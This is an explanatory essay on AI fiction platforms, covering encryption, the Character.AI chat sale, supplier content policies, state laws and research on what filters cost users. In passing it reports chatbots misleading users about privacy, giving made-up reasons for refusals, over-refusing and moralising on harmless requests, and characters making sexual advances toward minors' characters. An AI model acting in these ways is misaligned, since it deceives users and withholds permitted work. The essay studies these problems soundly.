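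NovelAI says that the user's browser encrypts each story before storing it on NovelAI's servers, and that the company can't read it. A user who resets a forgotten password loses every story stored there because NovelAI can't recover them, which makes the claim more believable.

AI Dungeon's present promise about private text is only a rule for its staff. A company can break or change a rule like that, whereas NovelAI's staff would need a key they don't have. But NovelAI's encryption covers stories only while they are in storage. If the woman writes her story there, this is roughly what happens each time she asks for another passage:

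1. Her browser fetches the encrypted story and decrypts it, so that she can read and edit it.
2. She adds a sentence, and the software selects the recent text and notes that the model needs.
3. The browser sends this text over HTTPS, which encrypts it on the way so that nobody in between can read it. NovelAI's server decrypts it on arrival.
4. The server splits the readable text into tokens, and the model calculates what is likely to come next.
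5. The server sends the new passage back over the same kind of connection.
6. Her browser adds the passage to the story, encrypts the story again and stores it.

The server needs readable text for the fourth step. The model continues a story using what it has learned about which words tend to follow which, and good encryption removes those patterns from the text. Researchers have developed ways to calculate with encrypted data, but NovelAI evidently doesn't use them here, since it tells users that these requests contain unencrypted parts of their stories.

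While the server has the readable text, software there could run it through a filter, save a copy or forward it to another company. The woman couldn't tell, because she would get her next passage either way. NovelAI says it doesn't store or log the unencrypted text. That may well be true, but it is a promise about the company's behaviour, like AI Dungeon's, and the encryption in storage doesn't enforce it.

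By the time the woman finishes a novel, the server will have received nearly all of it in readable form, not only "parts". It will have received most sentences dozens of times, because a context window of 8,192 tokens, with about 150 new tokens each turn, holds a sentence for around 50 turns.

With NovelAI's system, the researcher who downloaded stories through the April 2021 flaw would have gotten only scrambled text. Latitude's staff would also have been unable to read a flagged player's older stories. The system would not have prevented the Taskup leak, because OpenAI needed readable text to generate the stories. A writer who wants complete protection from the platform has to run the model on their own computer.

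### What Character.AI has to sell

If a company can't read its users' old stories, it has little to sell in a bankruptcy. Character.AI can offer a buyer chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats are linked to users' profiles and IP addresses, which can reveal a user's rough location. Some contain sexual role-play, and in others users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

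Many of these users have probably stopped visiting the site. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office put monthly active users worldwide at 12 million (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). At least nine million of the US accounts must therefore be inactive in a typical month, and their owners may not know that anyone is selling their chats.

The data also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Unlike a blocked reply, which is usually a brief annoyance, a score can stay on an account for years and then pass to a new owner. The Illinois announcement doesn't explain how the company calculated the scores. If they depended on the company's filter, some users may have a score only because the filter flagged their vampire fiction.

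Character.AI users had reason to expect more privacy. The company's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the Justice Department's office found the policy as a whole "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. When a user asked the chatbot whether conversations were private, it replied, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Most people who ask that question won't check the answer against the privacy policy, even though a chatbot's reply isn't a contract.

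### The states' objection

Smirks and Pangs, which later won the auction, first offered $10 million and signed a contract on 16 November. Rijo (2026) examined the contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. It required a court order allowing the chats to move without users' further consent. Character.AI made promises in the contract about privacy, age checks and minors, but these would expire when the sale closed. The buyer didn't commit to any privacy or safety rules for the period after that.

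In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer could ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete chats, and sell the data again. They also pointed out that federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They wanted the judge to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and to set conditions for the rest.

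They also asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder. Delaware had registered the company only a day before Character.AI chose it, and its contract named no parent company or investors. On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that Character.AI then named the backer as Octave Advisors and that the judge approved the bidder on 24 November.

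The states had lost that point, but the court still had to decide about the data. On 18 November the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, had appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman. She advises the judge on which data the company can sell and under what terms. The same day, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced that he had secured an independent watchdog to review the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, which Nguyen (2026) wrote for Rayfield's department.

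### What the company says will happen to minors' data

After the auction, Character.AI answered some of the criticism in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It denied that it was selling data "to a data buyer" and said that the chats would move so that users could keep their characters and histories. It also said that no under-18s' accounts, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. The states had treated minors' accounts as part of the sale, so the two companies may have agreed to exclude them after the objection.

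Keeping histories is a good reason to transfer the chats of people who still use the site. Someone who has spent two years with a character would not want the court to delete it. It is a much weaker reason to transfer the chats of people who left long ago. The new owner could keep each account locked until its user logged in and agreed to the transfer, and delete the accounts that nobody claimed.

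The exclusion for minors is also narrower than the states wanted. They argued that state law barred the sale of chats people had written as minors, even if those people were now adults. The company's statement covers only the accounts of people now under 18. A girl who joined at 14 in autumn 2022 would be 18 by now, so her account could move to the buyer with everything she wrote at 14.

Removing the chats also doesn't remove what the company's models learned from them. Jones notes that Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The models are part of the sale, but the states asked the judge to exclude those trained on the sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight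 Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models they had built with personal information collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme.

Excluding the models would make the platform much harder to run at first. But Character.AI has recently built on open-weight models, so a new owner could probably fine-tune the original models again without the disputed chats. That would take time and money, and the characters might change again, which users have hated each time before.

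The News International reported on 3 December that the states were still opposing the sale after the auction. At the December hearing on the sale, the judge could block the transfer of the chats or attach conditions to it. But the contract signed in November requires a court order that imposes no obligations on Smirks and Pangs without its agreement, so strict conditions might lead it to withdraw.

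## Who besides the platform decides what an AI may write?

Outside companies and governments also influence what an AI fiction platform's model may write. A model supplier can block a scene, a payment firm can stop processing subscriptions, and a court or legislature can make some kinds of story expensive to offer. Users tend to blame the platform for all these restrictions because they usually see only its own message.

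### What OpenAI permits

OpenAI followed its 2021 demand to Latitude with a ban on all erotica, and three years later its rule was still about as broad. Brown (2024) quotes a draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Under the draft, the models were not to write anything unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica and "extreme gore", so a detailed account of Hale's wound might have broken the rule. But OpenAI also said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material.

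In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed the rule. Fortune reported that the revised Model Spec permitted written erotica and other sensitive material "in appropriate contexts". OpenAI described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

Sam Altman went further that October, announcing that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The planned "adult mode" would have written sexual scenes but not produced explicit images, audio or video. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that OpenAI's own wellbeing council appeared to oppose it.

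OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some employees had questioned whether it fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the likely revenue. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Steven Adler cites a similar worry about attachment as the reason for the 2021 ban, so OpenAI apparently had not resolved that concern five years later. The feature had no release date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

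All of that concerned ChatGPT. A fiction platform that rents a model through OpenAI's API has to follow the company's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply across its services. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026 and has no general ban on sex or violence in fiction for adults. It prohibits sexualising children, including in written stories, and OpenAI bans accounts that break this rule.

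Other parts of the policy are harder to apply to a story. It bans using OpenAI's services for "terrorism or violence". Taken literally, that would rule out every war novel, so OpenAI presumably means real violence. The same list includes "sexual violence", and a novelist can't tell whether a rape scene is acceptable. The policy also bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean role-play by teenagers or role-play about them. If it means role-play about them, an adult couldn't write a battle scene with a 17-year-old soldier. But the ban appears under a heading on teenagers' use of the products, which suggests it means role-play by teenagers.

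The policy's changelog lists no revision between 12 March and 4 August 2021, although Latitude says OpenAI changed its content policy that year after the two companies began talking about the stories. The gap doesn't refute Latitude's account, because OpenAI's content policy was a separate document until 2023, when OpenAI merged it into this one.

A policy that permits a scene doesn't guarantee that the model will write it. Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, tested several models in June 2026. Its *NSFW Model Testing Details* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "surprisingly open" to most adult material, except that it balked at sexual content. xAI's Grok 4.3 avoided difficult subjects by writing short summaries instead of prose. Mistral Medium 3.1 wrote violence readily, and sex when given more instruction, but was reluctant to produce bigotry and insults, which would make a convincing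 villain harder to write. These are one company's impressions, and OpenAI has released newer models since, but a writer who relied on the published rules would have misjudged what GPT-5.5 would write.

The rules are much stricter for teenagers. OpenAI's models must avoid immersive romantic role-play with users aged 13 to 17, and violent or sexual role-play even when it isn't graphic. Fox News reports that these limits apply even when the scene is presented as fiction. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version launched in August 2026 for every user OpenAI identifies as under 18, in which the chatbot uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. A 15-year-old might not be able to play the medic in that version.

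Those rules govern ChatGPT. For other companies' products, OpenAI has published sample policies on subjects such as "romantic or violent roleplay". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes them as a starting point for developers. OpenAI's binding rule is that a fiction platform may not expose minors to graphic sexual or violent content, and the platform must itself determine which users are minors.

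### What a licence can do

Developers of open-weight models have much less control, even when they write rules. Mistral released Nemo, the base model for Latitude's Wayfarer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people write with the model. Zhipu AI released GLM-4.6, which NovelAI offers, under the equally permissive MIT licence. Meta prohibits some uses of its Llama models, including the exploitation of children. Those conditions also apply to NovelAI's Erato and the larger Wayfarer, which are built on Llama, but not to their smaller related models.

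If a platform broke these terms, Meta could withdraw its permission and sue, but it would first have to find out.

OpenAI has made it harder for customers to replace its models with their own, because its policy prohibits using the models' output to train substitutes. Latitude taught Wayfarer to narrate by having language models play out thousands of adventures. A platform couldn't use OpenAI's models for that if it intended the new model to replace OpenAI's.

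### App stores and payment firms

Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard could force a platform to change its rules, since most platforms need both an app and a way to collect subscriptions. Users often suspect these companies when a platform tightens its rules, but there don't seem to be well-documented cases of one of them forcing a change at AI Dungeon, Character.AI or NovelAI.

The closest case involves ordinary video games. In July 2025 Valve removed some adult games from Steam, the store where Latitude had released AI Dungeon three years earlier. Valve said the games might break the rules of its payment processors and their banks. The independent games site itch.io hid its adult games from search the same month for similar reasons. A payment firm can't read private stories, so it presumably judges a business by what the public can see. That would make Chub's public catalogue a bigger liability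 than anything people write on NovelAI, which doesn't display stories publicly.

App stores will soon have a more definite role in California, where under a state law on age assurance the store or the device's operating system tells an app its user's age bracket. A fiction platform would then rely on Apple or Google to identify children. If a mother sets up a phone in her own name and gives it to her son, the platform may receive her age bracket instead of his.

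### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, including courts that award damages, but not private companies, so AI Dungeon's players had no constitutional claim against Latitude for filtering their stories. The amendment matters when someone sues a platform over what its model wrote, or when a state passes a law regulating such output.

Character Technologies raised this defence after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. It asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset, arguing that courts had rejected similar claims about other media and that "the medium makes no difference". At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

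On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all the claims go ahead, including product liability and wrongful death. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she said the company hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The company had compared its product to media that the law already protects, but in her view the question was how the product resembled them, which the company hadn't addressed.

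The ruling was narrower than the title of law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), suggests. Conway limited her view to "this stage" of the case, which left the company free to make a better argument later. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports.

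*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, says the ruling "misses the mark". The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis cursory and argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

They have a strong case on fiction. A page of an AI Dungeon war story reads like a page of a novel, and the player's half of it is plainly speech. It would be odd if the protection came and went with every turn. But nobody chose the model's half the way a novelist chooses a sentence. Latitude decided how to train the model and the player decided what to type, but neither decided that Hale would die. Conway could reasonably ask the company to explain why that doesn't matter.

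Even if the output is speech, a company could still be liable for some of it. The law has always allowed some lawsuits over human speech, and a person who talked a suicidal 14-year-old into killing himself could hardly avoid liability by arguing that they used only words.

A higher court might have settled some of this, but a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The January 2026 settlement then ended the case without a trial. Conway's order doesn't bind other courts, so the next platform to face such a suit can argue the point again, but it can't count on a quick dismissal. A company as small as Latitude was in 2021 might adopt a stricter filter to avoid paying for a long case that it would probably win.

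### Written stories about children

US law treats a written sexual story about a child very differently from a photograph. Federal law on child sexual abuse images covers visual material. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images, partly because making them did not involve abusing a real child. A written story is even further removed from a photograph of abuse than a computer-generated image is.

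Such a story can still be illegal if it is obscene, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book can be obscene even without pictures. Under the test from *Miller v. California*, decided the same day, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex by community standards, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

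A survivor's account of childhood abuse would normally pass the legal test because of its value, while a story written only to arouse might not. A classifier can't apply this test to one passage, because the test applies to the whole work and an unfinished adventure isn't one yet. Latitude's 2021 rule covered "suggestive" content and fantasy characters who merely looked young, so it prohibited much more than the criminal law did.

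Canada goes further than the United States. Its Criminal Code covers written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. It allows a defence for a legitimate purpose such as art, if the material poses no undue risk of harm to minors. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court also made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps to themselves for private use.

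That exception suits a diary kept in a drawer, but whether it protects someone whose story was written with a language model's help and is stored on a company's servers is much less clear. The same private adventure could therefore be lawful for a player in Seattle and a crime for one in Vancouver, and a platform that uses one filter for both has an obvious reason to follow the stricter country's law.

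### What California requires

California has passed two laws on "companion chatbots". The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The second, Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, keeps that definition but does far more to protect minors. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The table compares the two laws' rules for minors, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

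| | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Users the platform knows are under 18 | Users whose age signal puts them under 18 |
| Sexual content | No explicit images, and no telling a minor to have sex | No obscene material, including text |
| Romance | No rule | No expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Time | A reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it |
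| Memory of earlier chats | No rule | Off, unless a parent changes it |
| Largest state penalty | None | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation |

(For the rules on content, a platform has to take "reasonable measures". It doesn't have to succeed every time.)

The stricter duties begin on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law also deletes the older law's rules for known minors, apparently from January, so there may be six months when neither set applies.

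Neither law has an exception for fiction. SB 243 requires every platform, even one for adults only, to have a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The legislators were clearly thinking of a chatbot talking to someone in despair, but a cautious platform might also block the ending of a *Romeo and Juliet* retelling because it contains suicide.

The rule on romance is also broader than it looks. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says the rule covers romantic role-play, and AI Dungeon addresses the player as "you". If a vampire tells a 16-year-old's character that he loves her, the software has arguably simulated romantic interest in the 16-year-old. The same scene in the third person, about two invented people, seems to be allowed. A fully detailed account of Hale's death also seems to be allowed, because the law's list of prohibited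 behaviour doesn't mention graphic violence. OpenAI's rules for teenagers restrict both.

The limit on memory could affect young writers most. For users of 16 and 17, saving a conversation to continue later doesn't legally count as memory, so long as the platform doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law makes no such exception for younger users. A 15-year-old might have to restart her fantasy story every day until a parent changed the setting, and a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's couldn't change it at all.

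A platform can avoid most of these duties by excluding minors. It must then check ages and publish how it does so, whereas a platform that admits teenagers must assess risks, build parental controls and test them on families. Character.AI had already excluded minors from open-ended chat, and the law gives smaller companies a good reason to do the same.

An earlier, stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have banned offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as sexually explicit interactions. Few general-purpose chatbots could have met that standard, because no one can show that a language model is incapable of writing a sexual sentence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, worried that it might amount to a ban on minors using these products. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures", which companies can meet.

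As Parliament passed it in 2023, Britain's Online Safety Act requires commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages but exempts pornography that consists only of text. A site that generated sexual stories would therefore have been exempt unless it also illustrated them.

### Would these laws have changed anything in 2021?

In 2021, AI Dungeon might have fallen outside the definition of a companion chatbot in California's SB 243, since Latitude sold it as an adventure game rather than a companion. But some players did use it for comfort, and its characters could recur across turns. SB 243 exempts video games only if their bots cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and AI Dungeon wouldn't have qualified because nearly a third of its adventures were explicit.

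If SB 243 had applied, Latitude would have needed a suicide protocol, a warning that the game might not suit some minors, and break reminders for players it knew were under 18. None of these requirements addresses what the players and OpenAI were fighting about. The law's rule on sexual content covers images and directly urging minors to engage in sexual conduct, and AI Dungeon's stories were text. The law wouldn't have required the April filter or stopped Latitude's staff from reading private stories.

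Adam's Law would have made more difference, because it covers obscene text and teenagers were probably playing. But it only limits what a platform may write for a child, so an adult's private story about a child would still have been subject to obscenity law and OpenAI's rules.

### Should suppliers decide?

One argument for leaving the decision to suppliers is that they write the text. A ghostwriter may turn down a commission, and it is hard to see why OpenAI should have to write scenes it finds abhorrent because a platform's user asked for them. A supplier can also detect a pattern across many platforms, including ones like Chub that have no dedicated safety staff, and act within days, whereas California took until 2026 to pass a law that covers written scenes. OpenAI at least publishes its rules, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that models need a clear public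 framework for their behaviour.

The history of adult mode is the best argument on the other side. Whether adults could write a love scene with ChatGPT depended first on a chief executive's announcement, then on employees' doubts and investors' fear of embarrassment. Some of those concerns were reasonable, but novelists were not part of the discussion, and nobody had to show that erotic fiction harmed its readers. Suppliers also write their rules for a general assistant that people use at school and at work, so fiction has to fit limits designed for other purposes.

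California's legislators debated Adam's Law in public and passed it 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. They are more accountable than OpenAI, but the problems with memory and romance suggest they weren't thinking much about stories either.

A supplier's mistakes matter less when a platform can leave. Latitude couldn't easily leave OpenAI in April 2021, but a platform can now switch to an open-weight model with some loss of quality. A supplier's prudishness is therefore mostly an inconvenience, at least while other developers keep publishing good models. Switching models doesn't exempt a platform from a statute, however. If Adam's Law stops a 15-year-old in Fresno from continuing her saga, every platform that obeys it will stop her, so legislators have more reason than suppliers to state exactly how their rules apply to fiction.

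## What do filters cost users, and what harm do they prevent?

To write a precise rule for fiction, legislators would need to know how much a restriction hinders writers and what harm it prevents. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how restrictions hinder writers, mostly from users' complaints, but much less about the harm that restrictions prevent.

### What users complain about

Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied how Reddit users discuss the moderation they encounter when using AI for creative work (*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, 2025). They searched seven forums, covering six tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Midjourney, for words like "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments.

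Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the creative context. Systems treated horror and fantasy as violent and romance as sexual, including material that users thought "perfectly acceptable on network TV". Users of five tools reported blocks on harmless requests, and users of five found the decisions inconsistent. One image generator blocked a user's request for Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed the same request with Nightwing and Starfire, who are also comic-book heroes.

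Many users couldn't find out what they had done wrong. When they asked the chatbot, it often gave a nonsensical reason. One ChatGPT user correctly explained that the chatbot has no information about what triggered the block, so it generates a made-up reason from the prompt. A writer who revises a scene to fit that reason wastes their time. Another user described redoing a message ten times to find the offending words, which used up much of their limited message allowance.

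Some users also censored themselves. One person got so many warnings from ChatGPT's image generator that they dropped ideas because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings." They eventually stopped using the tool. One person's experience with making images doesn't show how many novelists do the same. But a company would find this self-censorship hard to detect, because its records of blocked requests don't include the requests people were afraid to make.

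The researchers also read the policies of 14 tools. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked text. One user waited five months to get an account back.

The study is a good catalogue of what goes wrong, but it can't show how often, because searching for words like "censor" mostly finds people with a complaint. Still, Gao and colleagues found that the systems generally blocked pornography, scams and hate speech, and that users of three tools welcomed this. The researchers left out Character.AI because it is a role-playing service, and NovelAI's forum because they found almost no moderation there.

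*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI, analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and 2,468 user-written character descriptions. Complaints about too little sexual content were "far more common" than complaints about too much, though the paper gives no counts. One user said the filter had begun to stop even cuddling and kissing. Others reported characters making advances in the middle of a wholesome family story. One user, who found descriptions of sexual assault triggering, posted a screenshot of a character describing coercive sex.

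*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) examined what 4,172 users wrote on Character.AI's official Discord server. Half of the users were aged 13 to 17. Their scenes set off the filter when a dragon attacked a village or somebody threw a punch. Meanwhile, adult characters made romantic or sexual advances towards underage characters that some of them played. In one scene, a foster father kept trying to touch a 16-year-old who had come to him for comfort.

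These young people encountered both kinds of error, so making the filter stricter or looser overall would have reduced one and increased the other. One of them suggested a better approach: "if you want to do romance the bot asks for consent". The sample consists of keen users who chose to post on Discord, and the researchers didn't have their chats, so the study can't establish how common either error was.

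Models can also frustrate writers by moralising, even when nothing gets blocked. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, models moralised more often in response to harmless prompts than to sensitive ones, so someone writing about a village bakery may be more likely to get a lecture than someone writing about a murder. Refusals can sometimes be welcome, though. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) explores how an AI could help creative writers by refusing their requests, using refusals that differ in message and tone. An AI that declines to write the next chapter so that the author will write it is acting more like a writing teacher than a filter, so this work has little bearing on censorship.

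Filters probably burden some users far more than others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, much of it fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users produced most of it, and some requested variations on the same story for months. A filter triggered by such a story might never affect most users but could interrupt one person every evening. The conversations came from volunteers on a research site, so the proportion among ordinary ChatGPT users may be quite different.

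### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

Replika is an app that gives each user one AI companion to talk to. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could role-play sex with it. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, without telling users first.

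Companions that had been affectionate the day before began answering sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Tong describes a man called Butterworth who had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app during a three-year relationship. In early February, Lily Rose started rebuffing him.

The sudden change gave researchers a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control that lets them compare people before and after. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and used software to classify their mood. The table gives their main results. (The shares of negative posts come from dividing their daily averages.)

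| | 1 January to 2 February 2023 | 3 to 28 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Share of posts that were negative | 25% | 38% |
| Posts with terms about mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share rose by only about half. The researchers found no similar rise in early 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. That makes the removal the likely cause, though they accept that posts alone can't prove it. Some people who posted in February may not have posted in January, and upset users had more reason to start.

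When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, they found that only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. Of those 34, 32 blamed the changes to Replika. Some people were therefore distressed, even if they were a small part of the forum. Reddit moderators considered the distress serious enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

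Surveys help explain the reaction. On average, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite car, brand or game character, but less than losing a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, so these were probably devoted users.

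The researchers then ran an experiment in which 320 users of various AI companions imagined that the company had just updated theirs. On a 100-point scale, people who imagined their companion staying the same rated how much they would mourn at about 8, while people who imagined it turning cold rated this at 51. The rating for a cold companion was 39 if the company let them go back to the old version.

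In a second experiment, 302 users predicted how much they would mourn after imaginary updates to their companion, and they expected some mourning even after improvements. They rated their mourning at 14 if the companion hadn't changed, 21 if it had become better at understanding language, and 40 if it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. They may be wrong about how they would feel.

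De Freitas and colleagues think a change like this hurts because users feel that the original companion has gone. Someone who joins an app that already prohibits sexual role-play hasn't lost anything, and people who want sexual role-play can choose another app. Replika users also experienced the new rule as a rejection by their companion, which might have been more painful than a notice from the company in a separate box.

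None of the experiments compared a sudden ban with one that users had known about from the start, so the claim that a sudden ban hurts more is still an inference, though a convincing one. It probably applies best to services where people keep one companion for years, as Butterworth did on Replika. The young Character.AI users whom Blake and colleagues studied moved between several characters as their interests changed, so losing one may have hurt them less. An AI Dungeon player whose swordfight is interrupted loses even less.

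In March 2023 Replika let customers who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. This created a second natural experiment, in which researchers could have checked whether those customers recovered and compared them with new users who had known only the restricted version. But the posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected end in February. They also didn't study minors, so their work measures how removing erotic roleplay harmed users but doesn't show whether it protected anyone.

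### Does AI fiction harm the adults who write it?

The studies of adult users mostly concern attachment and lost time, not violent or sexual content. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an analysis of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021. Some users had become emotionally dependent on their companion and felt they had to look after its needs.

Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 posts about what Character.AI users called addiction. Some users posted screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One user who averaged almost seven hours a day had hoped the app would cure their loneliness but found it made them lonelier. Another said the app had drawn them away from more harmful addictions, and a third used role-play to practise coping with situations that had set off mental health episodes.

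People who are already lonely or unwell may use these services more, so posts like these can't show whether the problems or the use came first. De Freitas and colleagues criticize earlier research for the same reason and cite an experiment that found AI companions reduced loneliness.

A filter would do little about the problems these users describe. Someone could spend seven hours a day on a chaste romantic roleplay without triggering any check for sex or violence. A time limit that users could set for themselves would be more relevant.

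Gupta and colleagues raise a more literary worry, that people who read only stories they have asked an AI to write will stop encountering other people's minds. They offer this as a theory and don't test it. The worry would also apply to stories containing nothing a filter would block.

Researchers could test the effect of the content itself by randomly giving adult volunteers a filtered or an unfiltered version of the same service for two months, then comparing their mood, sleep and relationships. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, so the claim that writing dark or sexual fiction with an AI harms adults is neither proved nor refuted.

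### Does it harm other people?

There is even less evidence that this fiction makes people treat others worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow writers over time and record how they behaved, and none of the studies described here did that.

Kieserman and colleagues found violence in the descriptions of 22% of the most popular Character.AI characters, compared with 12% of a random sample. The character was usually the violent one, and the user was often the target. So if users learn anything from these stories, it may be to put up with a cruel partner more than to become one. That would still be worrying, particularly for young users. But *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) points out that the difficult relationships between female users and male characters closely resemble those in existing romance fiction.

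The same gap in evidence exists for stories that sexualise children. Investigators have counted such scenarios on lightly controlled services, but a count doesn't show whether writing them makes a person more or less likely to abuse a child. A platform can refuse to write them on moral grounds without knowing the answer, but it shouldn't present its filter as a proven way to prevent abuse.

### Does open-ended role-play harm children?

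The evidence is stronger for children, although it doesn't show how common the harm is. Blake and colleagues documented unwanted sexual advances that upset young users. Families have also linked several deaths to chatbots, but the Character.AI cases ended in settlements before any court decided what caused the deaths.

The same young people also described benefits. Some used characters for comfort before an exam or to try out an identity, and 59% of users in the study had created their own characters. The researchers didn't measure wellbeing, so they can't say whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

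A study of this size could easily miss rare but serious harm. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that open-ended chat seriously harmed one young user in 10,000. A sample of 4,172 would have about a 66% chance of containing no such case, yet there would be about 200 cases among two million minors. The service could therefore be dangerous even if most users truthfully said that the chats were good for them.

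When Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, researchers could have measured the effects by comparing teenagers' sleep, mood and friendships before and after they lost access, with teenagers who had never used the service as a control group. No such study seems to have appeared. The ban was reasonable even without that evidence, because the possible harm includes death and teenagers who lose access can return as adults.

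### Where do blocked users go?

When a filter becomes stricter, people who want prohibited material may give up, find a way around it, or move to a service with fewer safeguards. Attempts to get around filters are well documented. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users trading tips on getting past the filter, and some Replika users looked for workarounds after the 2023 change.

There is much less evidence that users move to other platforms. Kieserman and colleagues warn that users "may turn to alternative, less regulated platforms", but they have no data on whether anyone did. Petitions that threaten a boycott are even weaker evidence, because signing one doesn't commit anyone to leaving. The 321 Replika posts that mentioned refunds suggest more serious intentions, but they don't show how many people cancelled or what they used next.

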